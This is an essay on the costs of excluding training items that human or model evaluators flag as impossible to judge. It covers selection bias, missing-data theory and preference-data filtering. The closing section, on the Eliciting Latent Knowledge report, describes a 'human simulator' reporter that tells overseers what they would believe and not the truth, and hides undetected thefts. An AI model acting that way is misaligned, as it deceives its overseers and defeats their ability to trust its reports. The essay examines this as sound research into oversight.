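# The costs of dropping training items that evaluators say they cannot judge

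## Why evaluators' flagged items are dropped, and what dropping means

Developers train AI models partly on judgements of the models' own outputs. An evaluator, which can be a person or another model, grades an answer, a proof or a piece of code, and training then makes outputs like the well-graded ones more common. An evaluator that cannot judge an item can flag it by saying so instead of guessing. Developers usually leave flagged items out of training or pass them to a better-qualified evaluator. They reason that it is better for the model to learn nothing from an ungraded item than to learn something false from a wrong grade.

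However, dropping items that evaluators cannot judge may skew training toward easy work, leave a model's conduct on the hardest tasks ungraded, favour outputs that happen not to trigger a flag, and keep failures out of the statistics. How large these harms are, and whether they ever exceed the harm of wrong grades, depends on how training uses grades and what happens to a flagged item.

### How grades train a model

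In supervised learning, the simplest arrangement, an evaluator labels each item, and training adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) so that the model gives that label a higher probability. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI had human labelers read a language model's solutions to mathematics problems and mark each step positive, negative or neutral (*Let's Verify Step by Step*, 2023). Their training set, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 step labels over 75,000 solutions. They used it to train a reward model, which scores other models' work.

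Many tasks have no label that an evaluator could simply write down. Few readers could defend giving a short story 7.3 out of 10, but most can say which of two stories they prefer, and preference comparisons rely on this. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had three to five annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and rate the pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale has no zero, though annotators could also answer that neither response was valid. A reward model trained on more than 40,000 such samples learns to give the preferred response the higher score, and it can then score outputs that no human has read.

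Reinforcement learning puts such scores to work. The model produces several outputs for a task, each output earns a reward, and training raises the probability of some outputs and lowers that of others. The direction depends on a baseline, a reference value that the algorithm subtracts from every reward: outputs above it become more likely and outputs below it less. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, is a convenient case because its arithmetic is so plain. It draws 16 answers to each mathematics problem and gives a right answer a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1. The push on answer $i$ is

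$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right. The mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so each right answer gets a push of about 1.73 and each wrong one a push of about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

This calculation treats mistaken and correct grades the same way. A mistaken grade pushes its own answer in the wrong direction and, by shifting the mean, slightly changes the push on the other 15 answers.

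### Why evaluators fall behind

Grading is manageable as long as the evaluator understands the task at least as well as the model does. Jan Leike, who had worked on the problem at OpenAI, described how that stops being true in the 2024 talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Evaluators often answer fuzzy questions, such as which of two responses is better, or whether an AI agent harmed anyone during a long series of actions. A company can pay people to answer these questions while they are not too hard, and pay experts when ordinary labelers struggle. But Leike argued that at some level of difficulty there is nobody better left to hire.

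Some projects already look for better labelers. Wang and colleagues judged that harder and more varied prompts needed specialists, so they required a relevant degree for science questions, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency for prompts in other languages. Over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part.

When an evaluator's grades improve a model, the model's outputs also become harder to judge, and an evaluator that was once good enough may fall behind. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained one model to write mathematical proofs and used another, a verifier, to supply the reward. As the proof writer improved, its proofs became harder to check, and the verifier might miss an error on a single reading. Human annotation was not an easy remedy, because it takes longer as problems get harder and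 errors get subtler.

Time and money do not solve every case. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes tasks that lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement goes wrong systematically. One example is judging how much a safety experiment on one AI system reveals about a more advanced one. People working on such tasks can err in the same direction, so asking a second person may not help.

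An evaluator who cannot judge an item can flag it if they realize this. If they don't realize it, they may make an unnoticed error by submitting a wrong grade that looks like any other.

### Flags on tasks and flags on outputs

A flag is an evaluator's statement that it cannot judge an item reliably, which is different from an unenthusiastic grade. A "neutral" mark in PRM800K is a grade, because the labeler has understood the step and found it, for example, technically valid but a poor suggestion. The annotators in HelpSteer3-Preference who chose "neither response is valid" were also judging the responses, although Wang and colleagues removed any sample on which at least one annotator chose that option.

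Some flags are task-level, meaning they depend only on the task. An annotator who reads no Korean will flag every Korean prompt, however good or bad the response. PRM800K's labelers could report a problem as broken, which did not depend on the model's solution. Developers can use the same kind of information to exclude prompts before grading begins. For example, the predecessor of HelpSteer3-Preference left out all coding and multilingual prompts.

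Other flags, called output-level flags, depend on the particular answer. PRM800K's labelers could also flag a single step that they did not know how to label, though they rarely did. The automated labelling in DeepSeekMath-V2 is a more elaborate example. The verifier writes several independent analyses of each proof. Where an analysis reports a fault, further checks vote on whether the fault is real. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score are upheld, the proof gets that score. If no analysis finds a legitimate fault, the proof gets full marks. A proof that meets neither condition gets no score, which in effect flags it. Another proof of the same theorem, with its steps laid out differently, might have received one.

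Task-level and output-level flags are kept apart because a model can make an output-level flag more or less likely through the way it writes, but cannot change a task-level flag by answering differently. The older literature on classifiers that may decline to answer makes the same distinction. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a "separated" rejector, which uses only the input, from a "dependent" one, which also uses the predictor's output.

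An item can be flagged even if no evaluator says they cannot judge it. Wang and colleagues used disagreement as the flag. They kept the three annotations of each sample that agreed best and discarded the sample if even those lay more than two points apart, taking this as a sign that the task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something. A length limit can have a similar effect. If a model reaches the maximum length before finishing its answer, an automatic grader has no final answer to check, because of a problem with the output rather than the task.

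### What can happen to a flagged item

Dropping an item means removing it so that it contributes nothing to the training update. *StepSafe* (2026), a paper on training models to intervene when a course of action turns unsafe, uses two models as evaluators. GPT-5.6 proposes a label for each step, and the second model checks the label against the visible evidence and accepts it, revises it or rejects it as unsupported. The developers set aside any step that ends up without a defensible label. Lightman and colleagues likewise discarded the labels of steps on which the labeler could not complete the task. They collected 1,085,590 step labels and trained on about 800,000, but the difference includes labels used only for quality control, so fewer were dropped because of flags.

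Deferral sends an item to a more competent evaluator instead of grading it now, so it differs from dropping only when such an evaluator is available. Shao and colleagues' procedure either discards an unsettled proof or sends it to human experts. In the last two rounds of training, the automated procedure replaced human annotation entirely, which would leave discarding as the only option.

A developer can also keep the item and give it a default score, a fixed value that stands in for the missing judgement. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes an experiment on school mathematics problems in which a correct number earns 1, the answer "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong number receives a fixed penalty. An answer that the grading program cannot parse receives the same penalty by default, although the program has not determined that the answer is wrong.

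Penalising an item because it is hard to check treats that difficulty as a fault in the output. The labelling instructions in *VersaPRM* (2025), a reward model for reasoning in several fields, require a good step to be verifiable from common knowledge, simple calculation or a quick reference. If checking a step would take extensive effort, evaluators must mark it bad, even though it may be correct. Lightman and colleagues used a milder rule, under which a step could count as positive or neutral only if its computations were easy to verify, and all other steps were negative.

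The boundary between a default score and a penalty is not sharp. A default in the middle of the scale represents ignorance, but one at the bottom acts as a penalty, whatever the developer intended. Both differ from dropping because the item still enters the update with a score.

Developers can choose how to treat answers that are cut off at the length limit. DAPO's developers first penalised them by default, then tried masking, which drops the cut-off answer from the update. Finally, they added a graded penalty on length, which began at 16,384 tokens (words or pieces of words) and grew linearly to −1 at the limit of 20,480. An answer of 18,432 tokens would therefore lose half a point but keep whatever it had earned for being right. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) presents the choice as either masking the whole answer without any reward or giving it a negative reward. *EasyPPO* (2026) shows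 that excluding cut-off answers can change what reinforcement learning optimises.

### Coverage, error and the reject option

The idea that a judge may do better by declining some cases is much older than language models. *Active learning algorithm through the lens of rejection arguments* (2022) traces the reject option in classification to work by C. K. Chow in 1957. Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), describes an optimum rejection rule and the general relation between the error and rejection rates.

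The rule is short. A classifier estimates how probable each possible class is for the case in front of it. It names the most probable class if that probability is high enough, and otherwise it rejects the case. The threshold follows from the relative costs. Let $p$ be the probability of the best class, let a mistake cost $C_e$ and a rejection $C_r$, and let a correct decision cost nothing. Deciding then has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_e$, and rejecting costs $C_r$ for certain. Rejection is cheaper when

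$$p < 1 - \frac{C_r}{C_e}$$

If declining a case is a tenth as bad as making a mistake, the classifier should decline every case where its estimated chance of being right is below 90%.

Two quantities describe the result. Coverage is the share of cases that the classifier accepts, and risk is its average loss on those cases. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) writes them compactly, with $s(X)=1$ meaning that the system accepts case $X$:

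$$\phi(s) = P[s(X)=1], \qquad R = E[\text{loss} \mid s(X)=1]$$

Answering more cases tends to lower a system's accuracy. A system that answers only the cases it is most confident about will usually look very accurate. Hendrickx and colleagues consider a system inadequate for practical use if it answers nearly everything but does so badly, or if it answers well but hardly ever answers.

An evaluator fits this scheme easily. It sorts outputs into good and bad, its flag is a rejection, coverage is the share of items it keeps, and risk is its error rate on those items. But in the applications that Hendrickx and colleagues have in mind, such as medical diagnosis, a rejected case can go to a human expert, whereas nobody grades a dropped training item. Chow's formula requires a value for $C_r$, which for a dropped item is the harm done by the missing grade. If that value is set close to zero, then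 under the formula the best policy is to flag almost any item the evaluator is not certain about.

### An example with 1,000 tasks

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose a model answers 200 hard tasks and 800 easy ones, once each, and an evaluator has to grade the answers. The evaluator flags its answers to 140 of the hard tasks and 40 of the easy ones. The table shows how many grades would be wrong if the evaluator graded every answer, including those it flagged.

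| | Tasks | Wrong grades if it grades everything | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, flagged | 140 | 63 | 45% |
| Easy, flagged | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| Hard, not flagged | 60 | 15 | 25% |
| Easy, not flagged | 760 | 15 | 2% |
| All | 1,000 | 101 | 10.1% |

Grading everything gives 101 wrong grades, an error rate of 10.1%. If the developer drops the 180 flagged items, 820 remain and coverage is 82%. Of those 820 grades, 30 are wrong, so the error rate falls to 3.7%.

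This evaluator is quite good at flagging. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a measure called rejection quality, which compares the share of mistakes among rejected cases with the share among all cases. The evaluator would get 39% of the flagged items wrong, against 10.1% overall. On the flagged hard tasks it would do little better than chance, if the grade is pass or fail. But the flags miss 30 errors, half of them on hard tasks that the evaluator wrongly classed as ones it could judge. Dropping the flagged items also removes 109 that it would have graded correctly, and changes the mix of tasks by removing most of the hard ones.

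### The case for exclusion

Dropping the flagged items looks like an easy decision on these numbers, because the developer loses 18% of the items and removes 70% of the wrong grades. The general argument for dropping them has three premises.

1. The evaluator knows where its gaps are.
2. An excluded item puts no false signal into training.
3. A missing signal does little harm.

If all three hold, known gaps are much safer than unknown ones, and a developer should prefer an evaluator who flags freely to one who guesses.

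People who work on training have given reasons for each premise. Ansh relies on the first in a post on the forum LessWrong about supervising models more capable than their overseers. The post suggests that a human rater, helped by a language model's critiques, pick the better of two responses and report how confident they are. The developer would then train the reward model only on the comparisons where the rater was confident. This makes sense only if raters are more accurate when they are more confident, as they are in the 1,000-task example.

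Cut-off answers are a fair illustration of the second premise. DAPO's developers worried that penalising these answers by default would punish sound reasoning merely for its length and so confuse the model about which reasoning was valid. When they masked the cut-off answers instead, training became more stable and performance rose. Another reason to keep doubtful grades out is that systematic mistakes can do more than add noise. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval concentrates a model's remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

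The third premise gets less explicit defence, perhaps because it seems obvious. Ansh remarks in a footnote that learning from a less capable labeler might still work well if the labeler covers only a small part of the data, such as the points they are very confident about. The idea is that a capable model can fill in the rest from what it has learned. Hendrickx and colleagues add that leaving out examples can even improve a predictor, for example by keeping it from fitting outliers, although they are discussing systems that also decline such cases in use.

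The conclusion also appeals because flags make the people in charge aware of a problem. Bowkis and colleagues contrast two ways in which an AI safety research programme could fail. In one, nobody finds a solution and everyone knows it. In the other, the work contains undetected errors and the developers are confident that they have succeeded. Only the people in the first situation know that they have a reason to stop. By analogy, a developer with 180 flagged items has a list of what the evaluator could not judge, while a developer with 101 wrong grades among 1,000 has no list of the errors.

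The counterargument is against premise 3, because a gap in the training signal can do harm even when everyone knows where it is. Flags on a model's outputs also put premise 2 in doubt, because when how a model writes affects which of its answers are graded, dropping an answer may itself act as a signal.

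## How exclusion tilts the training set toward easy cases

Evaluators usually flag hard tasks more often than easy ones, so dropping flagged items changes the mix of the training set as well as its size. Let $h$ be the share of hard tasks before exclusion, $f_h$ the fraction of hard tasks that the evaluator flags, and $f_e$ the fraction of easy tasks that it flags. The share of hard tasks among the kept items is then

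$$h' = \frac{h(1-f_h)}{h(1-f_h) + (1-h)(1-f_e)}$$

In the example with 1,000 tasks, $h$ is 0.2, $f_h$ is 140/200 = 0.7 and $f_e$ is 40/800 = 0.05. The numerator is 0.06 and the denominator is 0.82, so hard tasks fall from 20% of the training set to 7.3%.

Coverage is a poor measure of this shift. The example's 82% combines 95% coverage on easy tasks with 30% on hard ones. An evaluator that flagged 180 hard tasks and no easy ones would also have 82% coverage, but only 2.4% of the remaining tasks would be hard. An evaluator that flagged half of the easy tasks and half of the hard ones would remove 500 tasks without changing the mix.

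The hard tasks that stay in also have the least reliable grades. The evaluator gets 15 of these 60 wrong, or 25%, compared with 15 of the 760 easy ones, or 2%. Dropping the flagged items helped, since the error rate over all 200 hard tasks would have been 39%. But a grade on a hard task is still more than twelve times as likely to be wrong as a grade on an easy one, and the overall error rate of 3.7% doesn't show this difference.

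### Three ways for a grade to go missing

Whether losing hard items distorts what a model learns depends on why the grades are missing. Statisticians face the same question when people drop out of trials or skip survey questions. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst can ignore the process that causes the gaps. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* traces the three categories that analysts still use back to that paper.

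Hughes, Heron and colleagues (2019), in *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses*, illustrate three kinds of missing data with a survey that asks teenagers about cannabis. If a printer fault removes the question from some forms, the answers are missing completely at random. Weekly smokers might be more likely to miss the clinic visit where the survey takes place, but only because more of them come from poorer families. If the researchers have recorded family circumstances, those answers are "missing at random", a confusing name for gaps that the recorded data can explain. If users skip the question because they fear their parents will find out, and nothing on record accounts for that fear, the answers are missing not at random.

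The same definitions apply to grades. Let $Y$ be the correct grade, let $X$ be all the information about the task and the output available to the model in training, and let $D=1$ mean that the grade is missing. The conditions below follow *Is using multiple imputation better than complete case analysis*, a paper on clinical trials with missing outcomes.

| Kind of gap | Condition | A flag that would produce it |
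|---|---|---|
| Completely at random | $P(D=1 \mid X,Y) = P(D=1)$ | The evaluator runs out of time on a random tenth of the items |
| At random, given what is observed | $P(D=1 \mid X,Y) = P(D=1 \mid X)$ | The evaluator flags most long proofs, whether or not they are valid |
| Not at random | Neither equation holds | The evaluator flags flawed proofs more often than valid ones that look the same to the model |

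Flagged items are rarely missing completely at random. A flag rate of 70% on hard tasks and 5% on easy ones is enough to rule that out. Task-level flags will often be missing at random, since the model sees the same task as the evaluator. Output-level flags are more likely to be missing not at random, because an evaluator that says it cannot judge an answer may be reacting partly to a real fault in it. A developer cannot tell which of these two applies by inspecting the kept items. Hughes and colleagues point out that observed data can disprove "completely at random" but cannot separate the other two categories, so the analyst has to know something about why the data are missing.

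### When losing hard items costs only precision

A supporter of exclusion could accept that the training set tilts toward easy cases but deny that this biases the model, because a model learns what a good answer looks like for a given kind of task. If the evaluator flags 70% of long proofs regardless of whether they are valid, the remaining 30% are still a fair sample of long proofs, and the model can learn from them how to tell good ones from bad.

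According to *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Exposure Odds Ratios in Complete Records Logistic Regression*, dropping incomplete records causes no bias in a large sample if the chance of a gap depends only on the variables that the regression takes into account. This holds for any regression that models an outcome given those variables. Such a regression in effect estimates the outcome separately for each kind of case, so it doesn't matter if some kinds are rarer in the data than in the world. Hughes and colleagues add that when only the outcome has gaps, as with an ungraded item, the incomplete cases contribute nothing to the estimate, and filling them in with guesses doesn't improve it, unless there is some other source of information about the missing outcomes.

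If the 60 kept hard tasks were a fair sample of the 200, dropping the other 140 would only make the developer's estimates less precise. The standard error would be about 1.8 times as large (the square root of 200/60), and the developer could fix that by collecting more hard tasks and keeping the 30% that the evaluator can grade.

I think of this as a good argument with demanding conditions.

### Where the argument breaks down

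The argument holds only if flags depend on nothing hidden from the model. Suppose 100 proofs look equally good to the model, and 50 of them are valid. A human checker senses that something is wrong in many of the flawed proofs but can't say what, and flags 30 of the flawed proofs and 10 of the valid ones. Training then uses the remaining 40 valid proofs and 20 flawed ones. Even if every remaining grade is correct, the model learns that such proofs are right two-thirds of the time, when the true figure is half. Adding 10,000 more proofs flagged at the same rates would make the model more confident in the wrong figure.

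Economists call this the selection problem, and the standard treatment is James Heckman's, from 1979. The usual example is wages. An economist who wants to know how education affects pay sees wages only for people with jobs, and people who would earn little are less likely to take one. Write pay as $y = x\beta + \varepsilon$, where $x$ holds the recorded facts about a person and $\varepsilon$ everything else. Among people with jobs,

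$$E[y \mid x, \text{job}] = x\beta + E[\varepsilon \mid x, \text{job}]$$

The last term is zero if the unrecorded factors are unrelated to who works. Otherwise it distorts the estimate the way an omitted variable does. Heckman models who works, uses that model to estimate the missing term, and adds it to the regression. The correction is most convincing when a variable affects selection but not the outcome. For flags, that variable could be which evaluator happened to receive an item, if some evaluators flag more readily than others.

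The argument also depends on keeping some items of every kind. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) discusses decisions that determine whether anyone ever learns the outcome. For example, a court finds out whether a defendant reoffends on bail only if a judge grants bail. Defendants arrested for murder in New Hampshire may be ineligible for bail, so a model trained on outcomes may have no such cases in its training data. Its predictions for them would then be extrapolations, which could be right or wrong.

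De-Arteaga and colleagues tested this with records of 83,311 referrals to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County. Call workers decide which referrals to investigate, and the data record later placements outside the home only for the referrals they investigated. The researchers made a partly artificial version of the data in which workers correctly screened out a large group of cases. A model trained on the investigated cases did not generalise to that group. With the real data it did much better, giving low risk scores to the cases that workers confidently screened out. Extrapolation can work, but the researchers could not have told from the investigated cases alone when it failed.

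One remedy was to treat a call worker's decision as the label wherever workers almost always screened a case out. This doesn't work for flagged items, because a worker who screens out a call is predicting that the child is safe, while an evaluator who flags a proof as impossible to judge hasn't predicted whether it is valid.

Finally, the model must be flexible enough to learn the hard cases without getting worse at the easy ones. *Difficult Cases* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2014) gives an early example of a model that was not flexible enough. Twenty annotators marked whether each new word in a text was related in meaning to an earlier word. The researchers called a word easy if at least 17 or at most 2 annotators marked it as related. They trained a simple linear classifier with only two measures of relatedness, one from a dictionary-based resource and one from word-use patterns in newspaper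 articles.

Over 25 random splits of the data, the classifier trained on easy words alone scored 78.1% on easy test words and 64.3% on hard ones. Adding hard words to the training set raised the hard score to 65.4% but lowered the easy score to 76.4%. The dictionary measure linked "deck" to "buy" through obscure senses involving drugs and bribery, and training on words like these reduced the weight the classifier gave that measure. It then missed easy cases such as "stall" and "market", where the dictionary was right. A richer model might have learned when the dictionary was reliable. This one could not, so the mix of training items shifted its accuracy between easy and hard cases, though only by a point or two.

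### Weighting the kept items

A developer can restore the original mix without new grades by using inverse-probability weighting, which gives each kept item a weight of 1 divided by its chance of being kept. In the example, each hard task gets a weight of 1/0.3, or about 3.33, and each easy task gets 1/0.95, or about 1.05. The 60 hard tasks then count as 200 and the 760 easy ones as 800, which brings the hard share back to 20%.

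The weights also magnify the unnoticed errors. Each of the 15 wrong grades on hard tasks now counts more than three times, which raises the error rate from 3.7% to 6.6%. The weights reduce precision too, because a few items have so much influence. By a standard approximation, the 820 weighted items give about as much precision as 663 equally weighted ones.

Weighting cannot help where coverage is zero. Suppose 20 of the 200 hard tasks are in Korean and the evaluator flags every one. Their weight would be 1/0, with no kept item to apply it to. A developer who computed a single weight for all hard tasks might not notice, because the 60 kept tasks would still count as 200 even though none of them was in Korean. Coverage just above zero is not much better. At 1%, each kept item has a weight of 100, which also multiplies the effect of any mistake in its grade. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that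 the method also fails when selection depends on unrecorded factors that predict the outcome, so it cannot fix the problem in the example of the 100 proofs.

### Filtering out disputed labels

Several experiments suggest that discarding doubtful labels often improves results in practice. In *Noise or additional information?*, Jamison and Gurevych (2015) removed training items with low annotator agreement in five language tasks. This significantly improved results in four of them, with the largest improvements on hard test cases. In one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the score on hard cases rose from 0.330 to 0.361 and the overall score from 0.513 to 0.543. A stricter filter lowered the overall score to 0.499, apparently because too little training data remained.

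This result suggests that losing hard items need not hurt performance on hard cases. If annotators' labels on disputed items are close to guesses, removing those items can even improve it. However, Jamison and Gurevych generally chose the cutoff that worked best for hard cases on a separate development set. Their result therefore shows what a well-tuned filter can achieve, whereas a developer who drops every flagged item does no tuning.

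### Filtering out close comparisons

More recent experiments use preference pairs. A rater might flag a pair with a small margin, where the two responses received similar scores, as hard to judge. Such a pair need not come from a hard task, since two good answers to an easy question are also difficult to rank. These experiments are therefore better evidence about discarding doubtful comparisons than about losing hard tasks.

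Most of them use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For a prompt $x$ with preferred response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training, $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how far the model may move from that copy. The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so it can fall while both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one's likelihood falls further.

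Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, found large benefits from filtering out difficult pairs. They trained reference models on half of the data, measured the loss on the other half, and classed the pairs with the highest loss as difficult. Training only on the easiest 50% of the standard UltraFeedback dataset raised a Mistral 7B model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 12.5% to 28.9% on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 general questions. In a separate test, larger models could use more of the difficult pairs. The best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter model.

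Gao and colleagues argue that the difficult pairs are beyond the model's capacity, and that mislabelling is not the main problem. They flipped the labels of the hardest 40% and saw no improvement. That rules out labels that are mostly wrong, but it is weak evidence against noisy ones, because flipping random labels leaves them random. Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, address this by treating a reward model's scores as the truth. Easier pairs still trained better models, and training on the easiest 20% often matched or beat training on the full dataset. So difficult comparisons can be unhelpful even when their labels are right.

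Lin et al., in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, also report more accurate reward models after filtering for large differences, and *Less is More* (2025) reports better results than training on the full dataset after giving low priority to small-margin pairs. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), raising the minimum margin from one to five cut the number of selected pairs from 148,764 to 1,815, yet the win rate stayed between 36.6% and 39.0%. The strictness of the filter therefore made little difference, but there was no unfiltered run to show whether filtering itself did harm. The share of pairs whose preferred response came from a stronger "teacher" model also rose, from about 30% at the two lowest margins to 35–38% at the higher ones.

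Some results favour hard items. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) describes a method that selects the pairs with the smallest implicit reward gaps, as measured with a DPO-trained model. It outperforms five other selection methods with 10% of the data. In reinforcement learning, *Hard Examples Are All You Need* reports the largest gains from the tasks that were hardest for the starting model and the smallest from easy ones. The experiments used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer's reward with the average for the same task, so the model learns nothing from a task it always solves. The result suggests that flagged hard tasks could be especially valuable if someone could grade them.

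### Using close comparisons differently

It may be possible to keep a doubtful comparison in the training set without fully trusting it. In *RE-PO*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each preference label is correct and use it to weight the label in training, which raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by up to 7 percentage points.

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted UltraFeedback's roughly 61,000 pairs by the difference between the two responses' ratings, which language models had assigned. They trained on the larger-margin pairs with DPO, then used the 7,387 closest pairs for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates the preferred response and ignores the rejected one. They reasoned that DPO may lower the probability of both responses when the two are nearly identical. Imitation avoids this and still uses a response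 that may be good.

These are the AlpacaEval 2 results for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. The length-controlled rate corrects for judges' preference for longer answers.

| Training method | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 16.8% | 9.4% |
| Gao and colleagues' filter | 30.4% | 8.9% |
| DPO, then imitation on the closest pairs | 36.7% | 14.4% |

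In this comparison, the filter nearly doubled the ordinary win rate but did not improve the length-controlled one. Part of its benefit may therefore come from longer answers, a tendency Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Pang and colleagues also tested the filter more directly, with three training runs that were identical until they reached the closest pairs. One run then continued with DPO, one stopped, and one switched to imitation. Switching gave a notably better length-controlled win rate than stopping, so the discarded pairs contained something useful.

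The method's results depend on which pairs count as close. When Pang and colleagues used imitation for about half of the dataset, the length-controlled win rate fell to 3.8%, roughly where the model had been before preference training. When they swapped the closest tenth of the pairs with the next closest, the rate fell to 8.7%, below ordinary DPO. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of more demanding prompts, the Llama model trained with their method won 16.6% of comparisons, against 20.4% for DPO and 20.5% for the filter.

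## Why good behaviour on graded tasks does not settle behaviour on ungraded ones

Imagine that a developer has solved every problem with the kept items. The mix of easy and hard tasks is right, every grade is correct, and the trained model does well on all of them. Its behaviour on the flagged items is still an open matter, because it never received a grade on any of them. The reasoning behind this has four steps:

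1. Many possible models fit the kept items equally well.
2. Some of these models behave differently on the excluded items.
3. The training data cannot choose among them.
4. The choice therefore falls to the model's prior tendencies.

"Prior tendencies" covers everything besides the grades that shapes the result: what the model learned in pretraining, its architecture, and the kinds of solution the training algorithm tends to reach first. Machine learning researchers call this inductive bias.

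The claim that the data cannot choose is plain arithmetic. Let $K$ be the set of kept items and let the training loss add up a model's errors on them:

$$L(f) = \sum_{i \in K} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

If models $f$ and $g$ give the same output on every kept item, then $L(f) = L(g)$, regardless of what they do elsewhere. In the example with 1,000 tasks, the developer keeps 820 and drops 180. Even if each dropped task allowed only a good answer or a bad one, a model that performs perfectly on the 820 kept tasks could behave in $2^{180}$ (a 55-digit number) different ways on the rest.

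The same argument seems to apply to easy tasks. Every training set is finite, so the 820 grades don't determine how the model will behave on one more easy task either, yet models usually handle such tasks well. Logic alone therefore can't show that flagged items are especially dangerous. In practice, though, a developer can hold back some graded easy items, test the model on them and reject it if it fails, whereas nobody can run that test on flagged items until someone grades a few. The strength of the argument therefore depends on empirical facts about how much models that behave alike on graded items differ on other items, and which kinds of behaviour they tend towards there.

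### How far similar models diverge

An easy way to check whether equal scores mean equal behaviour is to train the same model several times and change only the random seed, which sets details such as the order of the data. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) gives an example in which two seeds both produce 60% accuracy but only 20% of the predictions overlap. That is the lowest overlap possible, since two models that are each right on 60% of the items must both be right on at least 20%. The example fits the argument only loosely, because a model that is wrong 40% of the time has hardly fitted the data, and models with the same average accuracy can still differ on many items.

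*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a closer case, in which three runs of one recipe taught a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. All three resulting models reasoned entirely in Greek, in 132 to 152 words, but the share of responses missing the answer line that the scorer needed ranged from 3% to 41%. Training firmly fixed the language and approximate length of the reasoning but left the inclusion of the answer line almost to chance. Accuracy also varied between the runs, so the three models were not equally good.

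Some evidence suggests otherwise. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared fifty pretraining runs of small language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes, and found highly consistent training dynamics apart from a few outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much models with different seeds disagree about the next word. Larger models came back into agreement late in training, but smaller ones never did. Models also agreed less on rare words than on common ones.

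The result on rare words matters most here. Models that agree where they have seen plenty of data diverge where they have seen little, and a flagged item is an extreme case of little data. The result on size is somewhat reassuring, because developers mostly care about large models. But agreement between runs does not guarantee good behaviour, since ten runs with the same tendencies could all do the same wrong thing on the flagged items.

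Changing the base model alters a model's prior tendencies more than changing the seed, which leaves most of them intact. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports experiments that trained reward models on different base models, including Llama and Gemma, with identical preference data and settings. The reward models differed systematically in the values they favoured, and these differences persisted as the amount of preference data grew. Tendencies from the base model's pretraining determined which values a reward model favoured where the preference data left this open.

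### Two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, makes the argument by imagining an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show if the system takes a given series of actions. Some actions might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, so that the picture looks fine. The predictor must somehow represent the tampering to forecast the picture correctly, so the developers train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" from the predictor's internal state.

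The developers train the reporter only on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would answer all of these correctly. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's own information into human terms, so it answers "no" when the predictor's state includes a theft. The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer. The two give the same answer on every scene that people judge correctly and differ only when a theft fools the viewer, which is when the developers most need the truth.

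If people label every scene, including those that fool them, they will sometimes record that the diamond is there when it is not. The direct translator's answers differ from those labels, which raises its loss, while the human simulator reproduces them. Training on all the labels therefore favours the wrong reporter. If people label only the scenes they are confident about, and all of those labels are correct, the two reporters have identical loss, so training no longer favours the human simulator but does not favour the direct translator either.

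Christiano and colleagues build on this benefit of exclusion. They suggest training an AI critic to point out how a human judgement might be wrong, and they accept that people would then often make no judgement. But honest reporting ties with the simulator only if evaluators are very rarely wrong when they are confident. If a developer collects a billion labels and wants none of the errors that favour the simulator, the error rate has to be around one in a billion. If 10,000 examples are enough to teach honest reporting, they estimate that any rate well below one in 10,000 would do.

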